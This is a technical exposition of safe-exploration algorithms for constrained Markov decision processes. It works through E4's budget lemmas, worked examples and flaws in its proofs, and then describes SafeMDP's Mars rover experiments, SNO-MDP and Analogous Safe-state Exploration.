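During wandering, the agent does not try to avoid harmful actions. It takes the least-tried action even if earlier trials of that action had the maximum cost. E4 controls harm only by limiting how long the agent stays in unknown states, which works only if no single step can cost more than c_max.

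### When to stop wandering

After t steps in unknown states, the agent stops wandering and begins its escape if

C(p) + γᵗ × (worst expected cost of escaping from the next state) ≥ d_U − c_max.

Here C(p) is the discounted cost of the visit so far. The worst case covers every action the agent might take next and every transition model in the uncertainty set.

If the inequality does not hold, the budget still covers one more step at the maximum cost and then an escape from the worst state it might lead to, so the agent can safely take the step and check again. When the inequality does hold and the agent must stop, the previous check has already ensured that the escape fits within the budget. The first step needs separate protection because the agent takes it before any check.

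The escape cost is an expected value, so a particular escape can take longer and cost more than planned.

The agent records the costs it actually incurs, so it can wander for longer when they are low. The pseudocode doesn't account for this, because it ends each visit after a fixed number of steps. If the costs are low enough, the agent may still be wandering at that point, and the pseudocode then starts the safe return policy in an unknown state. An implementation should either continue the visit until the agent is back in a known state, or force the agent to start its escape early enough to get back before the steps run out.

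### What the safe return phase is for

In E4, the agent's expected discounted future cost must be at most d from every state it reaches. If the agent explored again immediately after an escape, the total discounted cost of the two exploration attempts, measured from the start of the first, could exceed d.

The safe return phase puts time between them. The agent stays in known states for T steps, and its undiscounted cost over those steps is at most d_S − ε on average, where d_S is the safe return budget. T is long enough that all later costs together add at most ε:

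T = (1/(1 − γ)) × ln( max(r_max, c_max) / (ε (1 − γ)) ).

With γ = 0.98, maximum values of 1 and ε = 1, this is 50 × ln 50, which rounds up to 196 steps. Even if the agent incurred the maximum cost at every step after that, discounting would reduce the total to 0.95. The agent's expected cost from the start of the phase is therefore at most d_S, whatever it does next.

The simplest safe return policy is to stand still. Bossens and Bishop use a 10 × 10 grid in which hitting a wall has a cost of 1 and a "stay" action has no cost. A warehouse robot could also stay parked at no cost, but a drone that uses energy while it hovers may not have such a low-cost action.

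E4 needs a safe return policy from every known state, including those that become known during learning, because the agent cannot always choose where its escape will end. This requirement can fail. For example, if a robot learns about a conveyor belt that always carries it into unknown areas, the states on the belt can become known without ever having a safe return policy.

### How the budget is divided

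The Escape Budget Lemma sets the rules for sharing d between the phases. In the worst case, the agent looks ahead from the start of one safe return phase and the discounting is too weak to help. It then has to pay for:

- the current safe return phase, up to d_S − ε,
- the next exploration attempt, up to d_K,
- the visit to unknown states, up to d_U,
- the safe return phase after that, up to d_S.

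Setting the sum equal to d gives the smallest escape budget the agent should ever have, d − d_K − 2d_S + ε. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps between any two states, using the best policy for each pair.

The diameter D must satisfy D + 1 ≤ T_min ≤ T′. Here T′ is the smallest number of maximum-cost steps whose total cost reaches or exceeds the current escape budget, and T_min is the same number for the smallest escape budget. The escape takes up to D steps on average. The extra step lets the agent try at least one action before it has to leave. Without it, the agent could visit unknown states again and again without learning what it needs.

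**Known-state requirement.** For every known state that the agent has recently passed through,

d_U ≤ ( d − γᵏ⁺¹ d_S − C(p) ) / γᵏ,

where k is the number of steps from that state to the first unknown state and C(p) is their discounted cost. Seen from the earlier state, the whole cycle costs at most C(p) + γᵏ d_U + γᵏ⁺¹ d_S, and the requirement keeps this sum within d. The agent has to check each recent state separately because the constraint applies to all of them. It then uses the smallest result.

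The **unknown-state requirement** is d_U ≤ d − γ d_S. It comes from the same calculation, starting from the first unknown state, where the agent has only the visit and the next safe return phase ahead.

The safe return requirement is d_S ≤ ½ (d + ε − d_K − (D + 1) c_max), which means that the smallest escape budget must cover D + 1 steps at the maximum cost. If the safe return policy's cost is too high, not enough of the budget is left for an escape.

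The diameter requirement can be much stricter than necessary. Opposite corners of the 10 × 10 grid are 18 moves apart, so the grid fails the requirement when the escape budget is 5 and the maximum cost is 1. But the agent only has to reach the nearest known state, and if that state is two squares away, it can usually return in two moves. Bossens and Bishop acknowledge this and suggest relaxing the requirement in environments where moves are reversible.

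### A worked example

Bossens and Bishop give an example with the following values:

- Discount factor γ = 0.98, maximum cost c_max = 1 and allowed error ε = 1.
- Total budget d = 25 and safe return budget d_S = 5.
- Diameter D = 3, so an escape and one step of wandering take four steps.
- Known-state budget d_K = 25 − 2 × 5 − 4 + 1 = 12.

The worst case divides the budget of 25 into 4 for the current safe return phase, 12 for exploration, 4 for the visit to unknown states and 5 for the next safe return phase. Four steps at the maximum cost total 3.88 after discounting, so the smallest escape budget of 4 is just enough. The exploration and exploitation policies have to plan with a limit of only 12 − 2 = 10.

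Suppose the agent takes nine steps through known states, with costs of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, and then enters an unknown state. The table gives the discounted cost from each step to the end of this path, and the largest escape budget that the known-state requirement allows.

| Step | Cost | Discounted cost of the remaining path | Steps to the unknown state | Largest escape budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
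| 0 | 0 | 4.96 | 9 | 19.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.06 | 8 | 18.54 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.14 | 7 | 19.13 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.23 | 6 | 18.55 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.31 | 5 | 17.98 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.38 | 4 | 18.54 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.94 | 3 | 18.54 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.98 | 2 | 19.07 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 19.59 |

The smallest value is 17.98, at step 4. The unknown-state requirement allows 25 − 0.98 × 5 = 20.1, so it does not lower the escape budget. Measured from step 4, the remaining path costs 4.31, the visit to unknown states costs up to 0.904 × 17.98 = 16.26, and the safe return phase costs up to 0.886 × 5 = 4.43, which can add up to the full budget of 25.

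The escape budget is smallest at step 4, although the remaining path with the highest cost starts at step 1. A constant cost of 0.5 per step has a discounted total of exactly 25, so the budget can sustain that rate forever. Going back one row in the table raises the escape budget if the added step costs less than 0.5, lowers it if the step costs more, and leaves it unchanged if the step costs exactly 0.5. Step 4 has the smallest budget because it comes just before a run of high-cost steps and just after two zero-cost ones.

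An escape budget of 17.98 covers 22 steps at the maximum cost, since their discounted total is 17.94 and a 23rd step would raise it to 18.58. If the escape takes three steps, up to 19 are left for wandering. The lemma's definition of T′ gives 23 because it includes the step that crosses the limit. Subtracting the diameter of three leaves 20 steps of wandering, one more than the budget can cover. The paper gives an escape budget of 17.53, with 21 steps, 18 of them for wandering, and its path costs match a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.98.

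The stopping rule is slightly more cautious than the budget requires. After 17 wandering steps at the maximum cost, the cost so far and a three-step escape add up to 16.62. This is below the threshold of 17.98 − 1 = 16.98, so the agent takes another step. After 18 steps the sum is 17.29, so the agent escapes. The visit takes 21 steps and leaves 0.69 of the escape budget unused.

If each wandering step actually has a cost of only 0.25, the agent never reaches the threshold, because even endless wandering has a total discounted cost of 12.5. This is the case where the pseudocode can end the visit too early.

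The known-state requirement is also conservative about the next safe return phase. It is set as if this phase begins one step after the agent enters the unknown region, when the phase's cost of 5 would count as 4.9. After a visit of 21 steps, that cost counts as only 3.3. The agent could have wandered for longer, but it cannot know in advance how long its visit will last.

### Unlucky paths and repeated cycles

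The smallest escape budget of 4 depends on the exploration attempt costing no more than 12, but the planner limits only the average cost of exploring, and a particular path can cost more. Suppose the agent incurs the maximum cost on each of 30 steps before it reaches an unknown state. Their discounted cost is 22.7, and the next safe return phase could add 2.7. The total is already above 25, so the known-state requirement gives a negative escape budget and the agent has no permitted way to escape.

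The average cost may still be within the budget, because lower-cost paths can offset this one. But in the lemma, each path has its own escape budget, and Bossens and Bishop treat d_K as a limit on the cost of each path when they prove that the four requirements are compatible. A designer could avoid the problem by making the agent abandon an exploration attempt and switch to the safe return policy before its recent costs leave too little of the budget for an escape.

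Even when every cycle goes as planned, the undiscounted cost keeps growing. In the worked example, the agent incurs 5.5 on the way to the unknown state, up to 21 during the visit and up to 4 on average in the safe return phase. The total is up to 30.5 over 226 steps, or up to 305 over ten cycles. E4 limits the harm the agent can do within any period that is short compared with the horizon, so it protects a motor that cools down between periods of heavy use much better than a bearing that never recovers from wear.

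## What does E4's theorem guarantee, and at what price?

The main theorem about E4 covers both the policy that the agent finally returns and the costs it incurs while learning. Let δ be the failure probability that the designer accepts, U the number of unknown states and A the number of actions. Let δ_ψ be the chance that the uncertainty set for one action in one state leaves out the true transition probabilities. Bossens and Bishop then claim the following:

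- Near-optimality: with probability at least 1 − δ, E4 returns a policy with an expected cost of at most d and an expected reward within ε of the best feasible policy's. The number of steps and the computing time are polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ), the number of states S, r_max and c_max.
- Safety during learning: with probability at least 1 − (UAδ_ψ + δ), the agent's expected discounted future cost at any time t is at most d.

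With 91 unknown states and 5 actions, the agent relies on 455 uncertainty sets. Keeping UAδ_ψ below 5% requires each set to have at most about a 0.0001 probability of excluding the true values.

Near-optimality also requires that planning with a smaller budget lose at most ε of reward, a condition that appears only in the proof. The budget is smaller because the agent reserves part of it for escapes and safe returns. In the worked example, it falls from 25 to 9. For the two-speed machine with a discount factor of 0.98, that cut would lower the best value from 30 to 17.2, a much larger loss than ε = 1. Bossens and Bishop suggest raising the known-state budget towards d once most states are known.

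### How accurate the model has to be

The agent plans with estimates, so it needs to know how far an error in the model can distort a plan. Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma answers this for rewards, and Bossens and Bishop extend it to costs. If every estimated reward, cost and transition probability is within α of its true value, where

α = (1/144) × (ε/(STG))²,

then the estimated reward and cost of every policy are within ε of the truth. T is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, and G = max(r_max, c_max)/(1 − γ) is the largest total that a run can reach.

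The square comes from the way the proof treats rare transitions. It picks a threshold β and separates two sources of error:

- Transitions with a probability of at most β. A run of T steps crosses one of these with a probability of at most TSβ. The model may misjudge such runs badly, but no run has a total above G, so the resulting error is at most (α + 2β)TSG.
- Transitions with a probability above β. An error of α changes each of these probabilities by a fraction of at most α/β. The changes multiply over T steps, so α/β must be small compared with 1/T.

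A lower β reduces the error from rare transitions but increases α/β. Setting β = √α balances the two, and the condition 3√α × TSG ≤ ε/4 then gives the formula for α.

### How many visits make a state known

The error of an average shrinks like 1/√n after n trials, so an accuracy of α takes on the order of 1/α² trials. Since α already contains a square, the number of visits grows with the fourth power of STG/ε. Bossens and Bishop give this formula for the visits that make a state known:

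m = ½ A ln(2/δ) M² × 144² × (STG/ε)⁴,

where M is the largest of r_max, c_max and 1. The table uses δ = 0.1 and maximum rewards and costs of 1.

| States | Actions | γ | ε | Planning steps T | Visits per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.99 | 1 | 461 | 7 × 10³¹ |
| 100 | 5 | 0.99 | 10 | 231 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 24 | 5 × 10²² |
| 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 24 | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

At a billion visits per second, the visits required for a single state in the first row would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ years. The required accuracy α is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

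Even this count is too low by a factor of 4.6. The formula allows a failure probability of δ for a single estimate, but a problem with 100 states and 5 actions has 51,000 estimates, which must all be accurate at once.

The whole learning process takes longer still. An exploration attempt lasts up to T steps, may succeed only about once in G/ε attempts, and in the worst case allows one step of wandering. The proof therefore bounds the total number of steps by a constant times

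T × (G/ε) × S × m × ln(S/δ).

For the first row, this is about 2 × 10³⁹ if the constant is 1.

### What "polynomial" does and does not promise

A polynomial bound limits how fast the requirement grows. Doubling the number of states multiplies the visits per state by 16 and the total number of steps by a little over 32. An exponential bound such as 2ˢ would eventually become much larger, but for 100 states it is still only about 10³⁰, less than the 7 × 10³¹ visits in the first row.

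The number of states can also grow exponentially with the number of variables used to describe them. If ten sensors each have ten possible readings, there are 10¹⁰ states. Bossens and Bishop describe E4 as particularly suitable for problems with few states.

The formula gives enough visits for the worst case, and a real agent may plan well after far fewer. But the safety guarantee relies on that number. If a designer declares a state known after fewer visits, such as 50, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the planned cost is within ε of the true cost.

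### Which relaxations help

The number of required visits falls most when the quantities inside the fourth power are reduced. Bossens and Bishop suggest estimating G from actual runs. If totals reach only 10 instead of the theoretical 100, the visits fall by a factor of 10,000, although past runs do not prove that a new policy will stay below 10. They also suggest starting with a large ε and reducing it later, but the agent subtracts 2ε from its known-state budget, which limits how large ε can be. In their grid example, the total budget is 10, so ε must be below 5.

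Low variance also reduces the number of visits required. If rewards and costs range up to 100 but have a variance of only 1, Bossens and Bishop calculate that a sharper statistical bound, Bernstein's inequality, reduces the visits 24-fold. Their formula includes the accuracy requirement twice, and without the duplicate the reduction is about 2,400-fold. For rewards and costs between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 0.25, so the reduction is smaller. A variance of 0.01 would reduce the visits 25-fold.

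Other relaxations shorten the process without changing the number of visits per state. The agent may find a good policy before all states are known, and it can skip a safe return phase after a low-cost exploration. It can also stop assuming the maximum cost for actions it has already tried in unknown states. Suppose an action had an average cost of 0.1 over 25 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding one standard error gives an estimate of 0.2, instead of the maximum of 1, which leaves more of the budget for wandering. But the true average exceeds such an estimate about one time in six, so the worst-case guarantee no longer holds.

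Even a combined reduction by a factor of 10¹⁰ would leave 7 × 10²¹ visits per state in the first row. A usable version of E4 would need a threshold chosen by hand.

### Planning in polynomial time

E4 computes new policies for every exploration attempt, so its computing time is polynomial only if each planning problem is. The exploration and exploitation problems are ordinary CMDPs with estimated models, and linear programming solves them. The escape problem is harder, because the policy has to stay within the escape budget under the worst model in the uncertainty set. Bossens and Bishop propose four methods:

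- A policy-gradient method by Russel and colleagues improves the policy in small steps against the worst-case transitions. Its theory guarantees only a local optimum. Bossens and Bishop argue that a large enough neural network would reach the global one, but they rely on a result about training with a fixed set of data. In policy-gradient learning, the data change as the policy changes.
- Robust linear programming allows for errors in rewards and costs but not in transitions, so they advise against it for escapes.
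- A larger linear programme adds a set of constraints for every model in the uncertainty set. They leave a full analysis to later research.
- Robust dynamic programming works backwards against the worst transitions, with the cost subtracted from the reward as a penalty. They leave this analysis open as well.

The polynomial-time claim therefore lacks a complete proof for the escape problem as stated. Minimising the worst-case expected cost of getting back would avoid the difficulty. That minimisation has no separate budget constraint, and robust dynamic programming solves it in polynomial time if the worst case can be chosen independently for each state and action.

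The policy-gradient route also has firmer support now, because Bossens and Nitanda (2025) prove in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that their method converges to a global optimum. With exact gradients, the error after n updates is of order 1/n. With gradients estimated from n samples, it is of order n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many samples. They assume that the uncertainty set is convex and that, for every model in it, some policy satisfies the constraints with slack. Their result applies to planning with a given uncertainty set and doesn't show how an agent could obtain one safely.

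### What the safety guarantee takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the diameter is small, which excludes traps, and that a safe return policy exists from every known state. The agent cannot check either condition before it explores, so the designer has to know that both hold.

The uncertainty sets for states the agent has never visited are harder to justify. Each set must contain the true transition probabilities, yet be narrow enough that a single escape policy gets back in time under every model. Suppose the nearest known state is two moves away and a failed move leaves the robot where it is. If the designer allows for failure rates of up to 10%, the worst-case return takes 2.2 steps on average. Allowing for rates of up to 90% raises this to 20 steps, which may exceed the escape budget. But if the designer assumes at most 10% and the true rate is 15%, the guarantee no longer applies.

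Data arrive too late to solve this problem. A common uncertainty set includes every distribution whose total difference from the observed frequencies, summed over all next states, is at most

√( (2/n) ln(2ˢSA/δ) ),

where n is the number of trials of an action. Two distributions can never differ by more than 2. With 100 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.1, the formula gives more than 2 for the first 38 trials, so those trials rule out nothing. An action that has always worked needs about 15,600 trials before the set guarantees a success rate of at least 95%.

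Bossens and Bishop therefore suggest building the sets from a Bayesian prior or from models written by an expert. They also mention sharing data between similar states, but note that current methods for this need fairly accurate estimates to begin with.

### The 10 × 10 grid

Bossens and Bishop also use their grid, where hitting a wall has a cost of 1, to illustrate expert knowledge. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and actions fail 5% of the time. The discount factor is 0.99 and the total budget is 10. At the start, the agent knows nine squares along the south wall but not the other 91.

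The expert supplies one model for open floor and one for each wall, in which moves towards that wall have no effect. All five allow failure rates of up to 10%. The expert knows that opposite walls are at least five steps apart, but not where they are. After moving more than five steps east from the west wall, the agent must therefore allow for an east wall directly ahead. In the worst case, another move east would certainly hit it, while any other action has a 10% chance of hitting a wall. Later, when only a few squares near the north wall remain unknown, the agent needs only the north-wall model and can wander for longer.

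The example shows how a little knowledge can narrow an uncertainty set, but it does not meet the theorem's requirements. Bossens and Bishop concede that the diameter is "significantly higher" than the five steps that the escape budget of 5 allows. A larger escape budget would not help, because covering the 18 moves between opposite corners and one step of wandering would take 17.4, more than the total budget.

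The safe return policy also has a problem. It has the agent stay in one square for T steps, which is 461 steps when ε = 1. If staying fails as often as the other actions, and a failure moves the agent to a nearby square, the agent should expect about 23 failures in that time and would almost certainly leave the single row of known squares. The example also has the agent escape to the tenth square of the row, which is still unknown.

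### Does a limit on average cost limit every escape?

The Worst-case Escape Lemma states that if the escape policy's expected cost is within the escape budget, the agent spends at most T′ steps in unknown states, where T′ is the number of maximum-cost steps that would use up the budget. This bound does not follow from the condition, because a limit on expected cost does not limit the cost of each individual run.

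Suppose the only way back is a door that opens with 25% probability on each attempt. If each attempt incurs the maximum cost of 1 and the discount factor is 0.98, the expected discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.98 × 0.75) = 3.77. This is within an escape budget of 4, for which T′ is five steps, but 24% of escapes take more than five attempts and 6% take more than ten.

The error matters for the algorithm because the pseudocode's fixed limit on the length of a visit can also cut off an escape that happens to run long. If the agent instead keeps following the escape policy until it gets back, the bound on expected cost still holds. Discounting helps, because an escape that takes four steps on average has an expected cost no higher than one that always takes exactly four. In the door example, the expected costs are 3.77 and 3.88 respectively.

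### Do the risks of repeated safe returns add up?

A safe return policy only has to keep the agent among known states with a given probability. The proof adds the chance of failure to the total only once, but the agent follows such a policy in every exploration cycle. If each safe return independently fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after 100 cycles and 99.996% after 1,000.

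Counting the failure once can be enough for a statement about one moment in the agent's life, because discounting means that only the next few hundred steps matter much, and they contain few safe returns. Counting it once is not enough for safety "throughout the lifetime", which Bossens and Bishop list among E4's distinctive features. A failed return can put the agent back in unknown states before discounting has had time to offset the last visit.

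The term UAδ_ψ does not accumulate in the same way, because a fixed uncertainty set is either correct in every cycle or wrong in every cycle. More data do not remove the risk that a safe return fails if the environment sometimes pushes the agent out of the known states. The worst-case bound allows for about 5 × 10³⁶ exploration attempts, so in practice the lifetime guarantee needs a return policy that cannot fail, such as keeping a robot parked with its brakes on.

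A weaker guarantee is possible for the start of each safe return phase. With a failure probability of 1%, a maximum cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.98, failures add at most 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 to the expected cost. A designer could set aside that amount in every cycle, but an agent that has just drifted into unknown states could still have an expected future cost above d.

### Limits on individual runs

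For users who want individual runs to stay within d, Bossens and Bishop suggest planning with a lower budget, d − 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a run's total cost. If the total follows a normal distribution, about 0.1% of runs then exceed d. Without that assumption, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of ending kσ or more above the mean to 1/(1 + k²), which is 10% for k = 3. Reducing the bound to 1% would require a margin of almost 10σ.

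The paper's suggested upper bound for σ uses only the variance of the cost for a given state and action. It leaves out the variation that comes from the agent reaching different states by chance. If every action in every state has a fixed cost, the bound is zero even when some routes cost far more than others. Half the largest possible total cost is a bound that always holds. In the worked example this is 25, and three times that is 75, or three times the whole budget.

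Bossens and Bishop acknowledge that the adjustment fails when too little budget remains. E4 is meant for settings where exceeding the budget on one run is "dangerous but usually not catastrophic". If a single excess is always catastrophic and the adjusted budget is too small, they say a different algorithm is needed.

### Experiments and later work

Bossens and Bishop report no experiment, and they list data and code as "not applicable". The grid only describes how the agent should behave.

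Later work on robust CMDPs keeps the worst-case planning but drops safety during learning. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, says E4 has solid theoretical support but writes that safe exploration "comes at significant training costs" and that researchers had investigated it in theory but not in practice. The paper's algorithms start with a given uncertainty set and aim for a safe final policy. Bossens tested them on inventory management and navigation tasks with disturbed transitions.

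Exploration bounds can be much smaller when the agent can reliably reach the states it wants to learn about, which an E4 agent is not guaranteed to do. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent repeatedly chooses a highly uncertain state within reach, travels there and takes a measurement. If there are S states, N measurements per state are enough and no trip takes more than D moves, exploration ends within D × S × N moves. With 100 states, 50 measurements each and trips of at most 18 moves, the limit is 90,000 moves.

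## How can an action be shown safe before it is tried?

E4 lets an agent try unknown actions and limits the harm by keeping each visit to unknown states short. Short visits do not help when a single action can be fatal. The agent must then know that an action is safe before taking it, and it can learn this only from similar actions. If it starts with a few safe actions, it can use their results to certify similar ones, take those, and use the new results to certify more.

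### How a safe region grows

Suppose a warehouse robot weighs 2 tonnes, and its operator knows that the floor's strength changes by at most 0.5 tonnes per metre. The robot measures a strength of 5 tonnes at its starting point, accurate to within 1 tonne, so the floor there can bear at least 4 tonnes. Every spot within (4 − 2)/0.5 = 4 metres must then bear at least 2 tonnes. The robot can drive to the edge of this circle and measure again. If the floor there can bear at least 3 tonnes, every spot within 2 metres of the new measurement is also safe.

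Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause turn this idea into an algorithm, SafeMDP, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Each state s has an unknown safety value g(s), and the agent may only visit states where g(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent knows in advance where every move leads and can take noisy measurements of g at the states it visits.

SafeMDP predicts g at unvisited states with a Gaussian process, a probability model that treats an unknown function's values at different states as jointly normal. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation between the values at two states based on how far apart the states are. After some measurements, the model gives a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state, with σ(s) smallest near the measured states. The agent uses the interval μ(s) ± √β σ(s), where β controls how cautious the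 agent is. The lower end of this interval is l(s).

In each round, a new state s has to pass three tests before it joins the safe region:

- **Safety.** Some state s′ in the current region satisfies l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h, where d is distance and L is the most that g can change per unit of distance.
- **Reachability.** A single move from the current region leads to s.
- **Returnability.** A path leads from s back to the current region, using only states that pass the safety test. This excludes safe islands.

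The agent then chooses where to measure next from the "expanders", states where the best plausible measurement would certify at least one new state as safe. It picks the expander with the widest interval and takes the shortest safe path to it. It stops when the intervals of all expanders are narrower than a tolerance ε.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits a state below the threshold. It also eventually certifies every state that this kind of expansion could reach if the agent knew g to within ε. The proof requires

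β = 2B + 300 I ln³(t/δ),

where t is the number of measurements, B bounds how irregular g can be, and I is the most information that t measurements could give about g. The growth of β with t allows the guarantee to cover the whole run.

### SafeMDP on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on real elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The area has a hill the rover cannot climb and a crater it cannot leave. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 degrees, a rise of 47 cm per metre. Downhill moves are always within the limit, so only the returnability test keeps the rover out of the crater.

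The Gaussian process models the height of the ground, with a standard deviation of 10 metres and a correlation that fades over about 14.5 metres. With these settings, a one-metre move over unmeasured ground has about a 30% chance of being too steep. Nearby measurements reduce this uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts a climb of 10 cm with a standard deviation of 20 cm. The test takes the worst plausible climb to be 1.41 standard deviations above the prediction, which is 38 cm here, so the rover may go. If the standard deviation were 30 cm, the worst plausible climb would be 52 cm, and the rover would have to take more measurements first.

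In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach, without an unsafe move. Four other methods did worse:

- Without the returnability test, the rover soon got stuck.
- Without the safety test, it crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.
- A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move.
- Without expanders, the rover stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

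The experiment supports each part of the design, but it does not test the theorem, because the researchers fixed β at 2. The interval therefore extends 1.41 standard deviations on each side. With δ = 0.1 and 525 measurements, the theorem would require more than 400 standard deviations even with I = 1, and the rover could have certified almost nothing. At 1.41 standard deviations, the true value falls below the lower limit about 8% of the time, if the model is right. With this choice, the researchers aimed for safety in each round, not over the whole run. The margin between 25 and 30 degrees also helped by leaving the rover an extra 11 cm of climb per metre.

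### Expanding first and earning reward afterwards

SafeMDP explores without regard to reward. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, present SNO-MDP, which first expands the safe region as SafeMDP does. It then maximises an optimistic estimate of the reward, which it models with a second Gaussian process. The agent stays inside the safe region during this second stage, so optimism about reward cannot lead it into danger.

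Expanding the region as far as possible can waste a lot of time on areas with little reward. Wachi and Sui therefore add an early stopping rule, ES². The agent makes a plan in which it may enter any state that could still turn out to be safe. It values certified states at their lowest plausible reward and the others at their highest. If the best plan still stays among certified states, further expansion cannot increase the reward, and the agent moves to the second stage. For example, it would stop if certified states gave a reward of at least 0.6 per step and no other state could give more than 0.5.

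A variant, P-ES², also accounts for how likely each uncertified state is to be safe. It tends to stop sooner, but it has no proof of near-optimal reward. Neither rule affects safety, because the agent visits only certified states.

Wachi and Sui tested these methods on a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain. They counted slopes above 25 degrees as unsafe and generated the reward randomly. The table gives each method's total reward as a share of what an agent would get if it knew the reward and safety functions from the start.

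| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier method that pursues reward while it expands | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action. SNO-MDP's advantage came mostly from early stopping, without which it earned less than the earlier method. In a second test, on randomly generated 20 by 20 grids, SNO-MDP reached the optimal reward after it switched stages, while SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes stayed in a low-reward part of the grid because it had not expanded far enough.

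Both SafeMDP and SNO-MDP need a known, deterministic transition model. On Mars, the model assumes that every move takes the rover to the intended square, so the only unknown is whether the move is too steep. If the wheels sometimes slipped sideways, the rover would first have to learn which squares it might end up in, then certify all of them.

### Safe sets when outcomes are random

Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), by Roderick and colleagues, handles unknown and random transitions. The agent knows the reward of every state-action pair, and a negative reward marks a dangerous action. The difficulty is that harm can become unavoidable before it occurs. For example, a tightrope walker who loses balance may have no action left that prevents the fall.

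ASE therefore certifies whole sets of state-action pairs. A set is closed if every state its actions might lead to also has an action in the set. An agent that starts inside a closed set and takes only actions in the set can stay inside forever. A closed set is safe if it contains no negative rewards.

A set is communicating if it is closed and the agent can get from any of its states to any other, with probability 1, without leaving the set. Suppose a robot can move freely between rooms A and B, and a one-way door leads from B to a harmless room C. The three rooms together form a safe set but not a communicating one, because the robot cannot get back from C.

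### The analogy function

To learn about an action without taking it, the agent uses an analogy that the designer provides. It has two parts. The function α matches each outcome s′ of one action with an outcome of another. The distance Δ limits how much the probabilities of matching outcomes can differ in total:

Σ | P(s′ | s, a) − P(α(s′) | s̃, ã) | ≤ Δ,

where the sum runs over all outcomes s′ of action a in state s, and (s̃, ã) is the analogous pair.

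Roderick and colleagues describe a tightrope walker with two ropes, a practice rope near the ground and a real one between two towers. The function α matches each position on the practice rope with the same position on the real rope. If the ropes behave identically, Δ is zero, and each practice step gives as much information about the real rope as a step on it would.

The agent puts an interval around the estimated outcome probabilities of each action it has tried. For an untried action, it takes the estimate from the analogous action and widens the interval by Δ. When an action's interval is narrow enough, the agent treats the list of possible outcomes as known and considers adding the action to its safe set. It discards candidates that it cannot reach, that have no way back, or that might lead outside the set. Since discarding one action can cut off another, it repeats these checks until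 nothing changes.

### Goal, exploration and switching policies

ASE plans with three policies. The goal policy earns the most reward in an optimistic model. Its route consists of all the state-action pairs that the agent might visit under that model. The exploration policy visits safe actions whose results would help to certify the route, and the switching policy takes the agent to the route. At each step, the agent chooses among them as follows:

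- If part of the route is not yet in the safe set, it follows the exploration policy.
- If the whole route is in the safe set and the agent is on it, it follows the goal policy.
- If the whole route is in the safe set but the agent is somewhere else, it follows the switching policy.

The optimistic model may be wrong, so the goal policy can take the agent to an unexpected state. That state is still in the safe set because the set is closed. E4 also uses different policies for different tasks, but its escape policy brings the agent back from states that ASE would not have let it enter.

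The goal policy also determines what the agent practises. ASE finds the first action on the route that is not yet certified and searches outwards from it, one step at a time, for a possible way back. When it reaches an action whose outcomes are still too uncertain, it looks for analogous actions inside the safe set and has the agent try them. A walker who wants to cross the real rope would practise turning around as well as walking forward. If the search finds nothing useful to practise, ASE marks the action as unsafe and plans another route.

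### Five assumptions

The theorem about ASE rests on five assumptions:

1. **The agent starts with a safe, communicating set.** Without one, it could not take even its first step safely. The set must be communicating so that the agent can try out its actions without getting stuck.
2. **The set of all safe, returnable actions is communicating.** ASE aims to match the best policy within this set. The comparison would be unfair if that policy used states that the agent could never reach from its starting point.
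3. **Travel within a communicating set is reasonably fast.** From anywhere in the set, the agent must have at least a 50% chance of reaching a given state within H_com steps, where H_com grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. The agent needs this because it travels back and forth between the places where it practises and the places where it uses the results.
4. **The agent knows a minimum transition probability τ.** Every outcome of an action has a probability of either zero or at least τ. This allows the agent to rule out an outcome after a finite number of trials.
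5. **Ways back resemble actions that the agent can already practise.** For any safe action at the edge of the current set, there must be a way back on which every uncertified action has an analogous action inside the set, at a distance of at most τ/4. Otherwise the expansion could stall and leave the agent with a poor policy forever.

The third assumption fails if, for example, each attempt to move forward succeeds a quarter of the time and otherwise sets the agent back one place. The expected travel time then roughly triples with each extra place. Roderick and colleagues also give as an example a random walk that is equally likely to go either way, but its travel time grows only with the square of the distance, so it does not violate the assumption.

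Safety depends on the first and fourth assumptions and on the rewards and analogies being correct. If another assumption fails, the agent may earn less reward, but it still takes only certified actions.

### Why the agent needs a minimum probability

No finite number of trials can rule out an arbitrarily rare outcome. If the agent has tried an action 1,000 times without falling, the chance of a fall on each try may still be one in 10,000. If the agent kept repeating the action forever, a risk of that size would eventually lead to a fall, so the agent could never justifiably certify the action as safe.

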